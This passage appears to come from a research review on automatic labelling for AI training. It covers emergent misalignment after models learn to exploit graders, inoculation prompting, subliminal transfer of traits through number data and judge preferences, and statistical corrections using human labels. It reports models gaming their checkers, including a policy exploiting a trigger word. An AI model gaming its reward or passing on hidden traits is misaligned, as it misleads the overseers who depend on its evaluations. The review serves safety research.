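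Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B became more misaligned after training only on the articles about the loopholes, before they had earned any reward for cheating. Anthropic had not found this in its own model. When the researchers combined the articles with the prompts, misalignment rose in three models but fell in GPT-OSS 120B. They conclude that their models consistently learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned.

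*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides further evidence that cheating itself contributes to misalignment. Misalignment rose when models began to exploit their graders, but not in runs where the model never learned to do so. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not choose which models would discover the exploit.

How the model understands the cheating also seems to matter. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this setting. The grader still rewards the same behavior, but it no longer conflicts with the instructions. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained this way were about as well aligned as models that had never cheated. Training a model on documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behavior did not protect it from misalignment, even though the model then expressed that belief when asked.

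The evidence for inoculation is mixed. A LessWrong reader pointed out that, in experiments by Golechha and colleagues, a prompt asking the model to cheat produced the highest average misalignment. The reader also noted that the error bars were wide and most of the rates were low.

If the meaning of the behavior matters, not every false accept carries this risk. Zhang notes that the wrong programs in his study looked like honest attempts that happened to pass weak tests, so rewarding them may not teach a model to cheat. No one has tested this directly. If so, two graders with the same false-accept rate could have very different effects on a model's behavior on other tasks, depending on whether the model earns its undeserved rewards by mistake or by deception.

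### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Automatic labels may also transmit traits that have nothing to do with the task. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered a related effect called subliminal learning. They told a language model that it loved a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then trained another copy of the model on the rest. When they asked the second model for its favorite animal, it named the first model's favorite more often than it had before that training.

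People who inspected this data would find only numbers. The effect was strongest when the teacher, which wrote the numbers, and the student, which trained on them, came from the same base model. A plausible explanation is that the two models share internal connections between animals and numbers, which would differ in another base model. Imitating the teacher's slightly unusual choice of numbers would then also strengthen the student's animal preference.

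Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. In their experiments with open models, the effect was strongest when this added set was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

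How often the trait appeared also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student was trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, with an opening line that called the student ChatGPT. When the test used the same line, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. The share was 13.0% with no opening line and 0.9% with one that called the student Qwen. A developer who tested the student under only one of these conditions could miss the trait or greatly overestimate it.

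In these experiments, the student copied the teacher's text. A judge can also pass on a trait through its choices alone, without writing any text for the student. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the model, told that it loved cats, lions or pandas, chose the best and worst sequences. Training the first model on these choices made it more likely to pick the judge's animal, while training it on reversed labels made it less likely. The effect was weakest for pandas.

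This design made the bias easier to transmit than it would normally be. The researchers scored each sequence by how much more likely it was under the animal-loving judge than under a neutral one, so the score reflected little except the bias, whereas an ordinary judge's score also reflects its other preferences.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) kept those preferences in the score and used standard GRPO. The students wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and the judge was the student's base model with an added preference for one animal. Kim and Choi compared pairs of runs that differed only in the judge's animal, and established a transfer in 17 of 48 settings.

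The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several settings the student's choice of animal did not change measurably. But the transfer disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, which shows that this difference caused it.

Judges gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. In the number lists, the size of the numbers carried the preference. These are systematic label errors like the ones planted in the arithmetic checker, but a person reading the lists would have no reason to notice them. The preference transferred only if the favored lists also moved the student toward the same animal.

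The same process could transmit more serious traits. Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these tendencies appeared in the students' answers. They detected no transfer of animal preferences when the judge came from a different model family. Using an unrelated judge may therefore reduce this risk, but not the risk of shared mistakes.

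## Correcting automatic labels with a few human ones

A judge's own labels can't reveal its systematic errors, but people can measure how large those errors are on average by labeling a small sample of the same cases.

Suppose a chatbot has written 100,000 replies and a model judge flags 8% of them as harmful. People then label 500 of the replies, chosen at random. They find harm that the judge missed in 4% of these replies and no harm in another 1% that the judge flagged. The judge's rate is about 3 points too low, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 replies is 11%.

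Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this method its name and extended it to medians and regressions. For a simple rate, it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. If a harmful reply counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0,

corrected rate = average automatic label over all cases + average of (human label − automatic label) over the sample

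The formula makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise, but doesn't push it in either direction. With n human-labeled cases and N automatically labeled ones, the standard error is

√(variance of the differences / n + variance of the automatic labels / N)

The differences in the example are +1 for 4% of the sample, −1 for 1% and 0 for the rest, so their variance is 0.0491. The standard error is √(0.0491/500 + 0.0736/100,000), or about 1.0 percentage point. The 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of 1.4 points, and it would take about 990 of them to match the corrected estimate's precision. The judge's uncorrected 8% has a standard error of only 0.09 points, so it looks very precise even though it is 3 points off.

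The correction applies to the rate, not to individual labels. About 4,000 harmful replies remain among those the judge approved, and the developer has identified only the 20 in the sample.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a different correction, based on the judge's error rates. In terms of harmful replies, it is

corrected rate = (share flagged − false-reject rate) / J

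If the judge also flagged 8% of the sample, it missed 20 of 55 harmful replies and flagged 5 of 445 harmless ones. J is then about 0.63, and this formula also gives 11%. Dividing by J makes the result very sensitive to small errors when J is close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates and their intervals can become unstable when the human-labeled set is small.

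### When the correction fails

A judge that rarely agrees with people can make the estimate less precise than using human labels alone. Suppose people still flag 11% of replies and the judge 8%, but only 3% are flagged by both. The corrected rate is still 11% on average, but its standard error rises to 1.6 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes how to fix this by multiplying the automatic labels by a weight between 0 and 1 wherever they appear in the formula. A weight of 0 leaves only the human labels, and a well-chosen weight makes the estimate at least as precise as it would be with those labels alone.

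With very few human labels, even choosing the weight becomes unreliable. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for normally distributed data in which the judge helps only if its correlation with the human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.04 for 500.

The sample also has to represent the cases the estimate covers. If people label only replies that users reported, both the corrected rate and the rate estimated from the human labels alone will be biased. The developer can't use the same labels to improve the judge. If they rewrite the judge's prompt until it does well on the 500 replies, they will find few errors there, and the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues note that both problems are hard to detect from the data, so the developer has to prevent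 them when designing the study.

Rare harms cause a more serious problem. Suppose the judge misses a kind of harm that appears in one reply in 1,000. A random sample of 500 replies has a 61% chance of containing no example. If the judge and the people agree on every reply in the sample, the formula gives a correction of zero and a standard error close to zero. But a sample of 500 with no missed harms is compatible with a true rate of missed harms of up to about 0.6%, or 600 replies in 100,000. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) adjusts its intervals for rates near 0% or 100%, which helps when the sample contains a few harmful cases but can't make up for a sample with none.

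The method works reasonably well in ordinary conditions with little trusted data. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used it to rank models on three sets of questions with known answers. With trusted labels for 5% of the cases, the method's intervals contained the true value 89% to 95% of the time.

The corrected rate estimates the rate that the people who labeled the sample would have found if they had labeled every reply. When experts disagree about harm, as the three psychiatrists did, a different group of labelers could produce a different rate.

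### Correcting the labels used in training

Even if we know that a judge misses 4% of replies, a policy trained on its labels can still learn those misses. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the same correction to the training loss.

Their main method, debiased direct preference optimization (DDPO), starts from the loss of ordinary direct preference optimization. That loss is low when the policy favors the labeled reply in each pair more strongly than the starting model did. DDPO changes it to

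corrected loss = average loss with AI labels − average of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

The first average covers the pairs that only the judge has labeled, and the second covers those that people have labeled too. When the judge and the person agree, the two losses in the second average cancel out. When they disagree, the correction pushes the policy toward the person's choice. If there are four AI-labeled pairs for every human-labeled one, each disagreement counts about four times as much as an ordinary pair, because it stands in for similar mistakes in pairs that nobody checked. Mixing the human labels in with the others would correct only the pairs that people saw.

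The weight w allows the human labels to come from replies written by an older model. If the current model is three times as likely as the older one to write a given pair of replies, that pair counts three times. But the older model must have had some chance of writing every kind of reply that the current one writes, because weighting can't add kinds of replies that are missing from the human data.

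Xia and colleagues prove that the reward lost by training on the corrected labels, compared with the best possible policy, grows no faster than

√(v/N) + √(v × d/n) + √d × (error in w)

Here N and n are the numbers of AI-labeled and human-labeled pairs, d is how often the judge and people disagree, and v measures the range of behavior the model can learn. If a better judge halves d, the middle term stays the same with half as many human labels. The result leaves out constant factors, so a developer can't use it to calculate how many labels to buy. It also assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and it concerns average reward, which a rare but severe failure may barely change.

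In most of their experiments, the researchers randomly reversed 40% of the labels, then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. The table shows how often each trained model's text won against a fixed set of comparison texts, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Labels mixed without correction | DDPO | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
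| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, with labels from a weak model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

For summaries and dialogue with randomly reversed labels, DDPO closed about 90% of the gap between mixed and correct labels. In the last row, a small language model supplied the automatic labels and a larger one supplied labels in place of a human. The small model's errors were probably more systematic than random reversals, and DDPO closed only 60% of the gap.

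The comparison lacks a model trained only on the 20% of labels that were correct, so we can't tell how much the automatic labels contributed. They may have contributed little, because when 40% of labels are randomly reversed, their correlation with the true labels is only 0.2. If the goal were to estimate a rate, such labels would replace at most about 4% of the human ones, and giving them full weight would make the estimate less precise. Training is a different problem, but giving the human labels extra weight also helped in the researchers' second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), raising its win rate on summaries from 71.7% to 77.6%. DIPO directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's replies to those of the starting model, without assuming the Bradley–Terry formula.

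Xia and colleagues tested only one proportion of correct labels, and some of the labels they treated as human came from language models. They measured win rates and left the connection with safety to future work.

### How much trusted labeling training needs

Egashira and colleagues tested a simpler remedy in their arithmetic experiments by replacing the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. When the planted error had made accuracy level off, using the perfect checker every 10 steps kept the model improving, though more slowly than usual. When the error had made accuracy collapse, as with the word "python", using the perfect checker every 10 steps only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the perfect checker every second step.

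In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the flawed checker eventually accepted nearly every answer. From then on, nearly all the useful learning came from the steps with the perfect checker.

With 256 answers per step over 500 steps, using the perfect checker every 10 steps requires 12,800 trusted judgments, and using it every second step requires 64,000. A program that adds numbers can make these judgments with almost no compute, but collecting them from human labelers would be a large project.

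In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked which examples are most worth labeling. They trained models on mathematics problems, using each model's own most common answer as the answer key. This works at first, but the model then reinforces its own mistakes until its performance collapses. The researchers supplied correct answers for 20% of the problems and compared ways of choosing those problems.

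To measure the value of a correct answer, they calculated how far it would change the GRPO scores:

value = √(sum over all answers of (score with the true label − score with the automatic label)²)

In the earlier group of eight answers, two were right, four shared one mistake and two had other mistakes. Using the common mistake as the answer key gives right answers −1.00 instead of +1.73, and the value of correcting it is about 5.0. If none of the eight were right, the value would be only 2.8, because the true label would remove a harmful update but give the policy nothing to learn from. If the most common answer is right, the value is zero.

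Calculating this value requires the correct answer, so it can't be used to decide which labels to buy. The researchers' practical method, also called CARE but unrelated to the method for combining judges, trains small classifiers to predict the value. It keeps the automatic labels that seem reliable, buys correct ones where they seem most valuable, and discards the other problems. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests.

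| Labels used in training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% correct, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% correct, where answers disagreed most | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% correct, chosen by true value | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% correct, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All correct | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Correct labels for randomly chosen problems did not prevent the collapse, and neither did labels for the problems with the most disagreement. Choosing problems by true value largely prevented it, and CARE kept training stable. CARE beat even the choice by true value, so better targeting doesn't explain all of its advantage. Discarding doubtful automatic labels, which CARE also does, matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues trained the other versions only on the correct labels they had obtained, all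 of them did better than when the remaining automatic labels were included. A developer with a small trusted set and a poor judge may therefore gain more by discarding the judge's labels than by correcting them.

The trusted labels in both studies came from answer keys or an exact checker, so applying these results to human safety labels is an inference. Human labelers make mistakes and disagree with each other. Their labels also take more work to use in reinforcement learning. One answer key can score all eight answers to a math problem and any new answers later, but a person would have to read all eight replies to a safety prompt, then eight more the next time the prompt came up.

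None of these studies measured how safety changes with the share of human labels. The nearest evidence comes from driving, where 30 minutes of human recordings cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but those recordings were demonstrations, not labels. To test this directly, researchers could train the same model several times with different shares of human labels, then have other people judge the resulting models, including on rare and severe harms.

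### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer can use human labels to estimate how often a policy causes harm or to find harmful replies for training, and the two goals require different samples. Suppose several judges all approve 90,000 of 100,000 replies and disagree about the other 10,000. Half of the disputed replies are harmful, and so are 2% of the approved ones, because the judges miss the same kinds of harm. The true rate of harm is therefore 6.8%. The table shows what the developer could expect from 500 human labels.

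| Where the labels go | Harmful replies found | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random replies | 34 | 1.1 points |
| Only disputed replies | 250 | No valid estimate |
| 250 disputed, 250 approved | 130 | 0.9 points |
| 142 disputed, 358 approved | 78 | 0.8 points |

Labeling only the replies that judges disagree on finds the largest number of harmful replies, but it misses all 1,800 that every judge approved. This gap is serious because judges often make the same mistakes, as the nine models in Kohli's panel did. The most precise estimate in this example comes from using more than two-thirds of the human labels on replies the judges agree on.

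The last two rows use stratified sampling. The developer draws a random sample from each group, then weights each group's result by its share of all replies. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) forms the groups by a model's reported confidence. The estimate remains valid even if the confidence scores are badly wrong, because the scores only determine the groups. Inaccurate scores can still be useful if they separate cases with different error rates.

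A random audit can detect shared errors, but only if they are common enough. If the judges' shared errors made up 0.1% of the approved replies instead of 2%, a sample of 358 would have a 70% chance of containing none of them. In mathematics, *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model's most common answer only if a program can verify it in Lean. Gupta and Joshi report that this came close to training on true answers, with one model averaging 35.4 under this method and 35.6 with true answers. No such proof can show whether a reply is harmful, so a check from outside the panel usually has to come from people.

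Labels also go out of date as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a model judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Human labels collected at the start of training would have greatly overstated how well this judge worked later. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* adds that its own diagnostics would not detect a mismatch between the labeled responses and new ones. One remedy is for people to label replies that contain features which have recently become more common, such as a new opening phrase or format. This could have caught the policy that learned to write "python", but it would miss harmful behavior that was present from the start and never changed.

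Rare and severe harms need a separate share of the labeling budget. A developer can search for conversations about suicide or weapons and have people label many more of them than a random sample would contain. This improves estimates for known dangers but misses any that nobody thought to search for. A search that relies on the judge can also repeat the judge's mistakes.

The developer can still combine these samples into one overall estimate if it records each reply's chance of selection. A reply with a 10% chance then counts as 10 replies, and one with a 0.2% chance counts as 500. Every reply needs some chance of selection, including those that all the judges approved and no search found. Large weights make the estimate less precise, because a single harmful reply from the least-sampled group adds 500 to the estimated total.
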